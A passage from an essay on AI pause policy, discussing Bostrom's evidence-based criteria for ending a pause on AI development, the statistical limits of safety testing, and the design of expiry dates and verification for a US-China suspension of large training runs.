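Fixing the cohort is a bookkeeping choice and doesn't make a child born in year eleven matter less. Reviewers should repeat the calculation with a wider cohort and publish both results. They should also settle on the longest pause they will consider, since on some wide views adding an option can change how the existing ones compare.

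The law should set the conditions for ending the pause. Bostrom argues that when the risk is uncertain, we should choose in advance a policy for responding to evidence instead of a date. In his model, researchers run a new test each time they have cut the risk by another fifth, and a system fails the test with a probability equal to its remaining risk. The launch moves earlier if the system passes repeatedly and later if it fails repeatedly.

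Such tests are good at exposing a very dangerous system, but they can't easily distinguish between similar levels of risk. A system with a 10 per cent risk passes nine times in ten, and one with a 20 per cent risk eight times in ten. If the risk stayed the same, ten passes in a row would be only about three times as likely at the lower risk as at the higher one. Regulators therefore couldn't rely on test results alone to apply a law that allowed a launch at 6 per cent but not at 7, and Bostrom warns that sensible criteria are hard to specify precisely.

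For this reason a pause also needs a default. He fears that a pause presented as brief could become a permanent ban without anyone formally deciding on it. A developer that pauses by using up its lead avoids this because its pause ends when a competitor catches up, whereas a worldwide prohibition has no natural end. He suggests that the United States and China might instead suspend large training runs for a finite period, with inspectors checking that the biggest computing centres are idle.

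An expiry date means that anyone who wants a longer pause has to argue for it, but it also risks ending the pause while the tests are still going badly. A government could reduce that risk by requiring a fresh vote at each expiry and giving legislators the latest test results and the original cohort's figures. It should also decide before the pause begins what to do if safety research stops making progress. The life-expectancy formula would then usually favour launching, and a government that wouldn't accept that answer needs to say so in advance.
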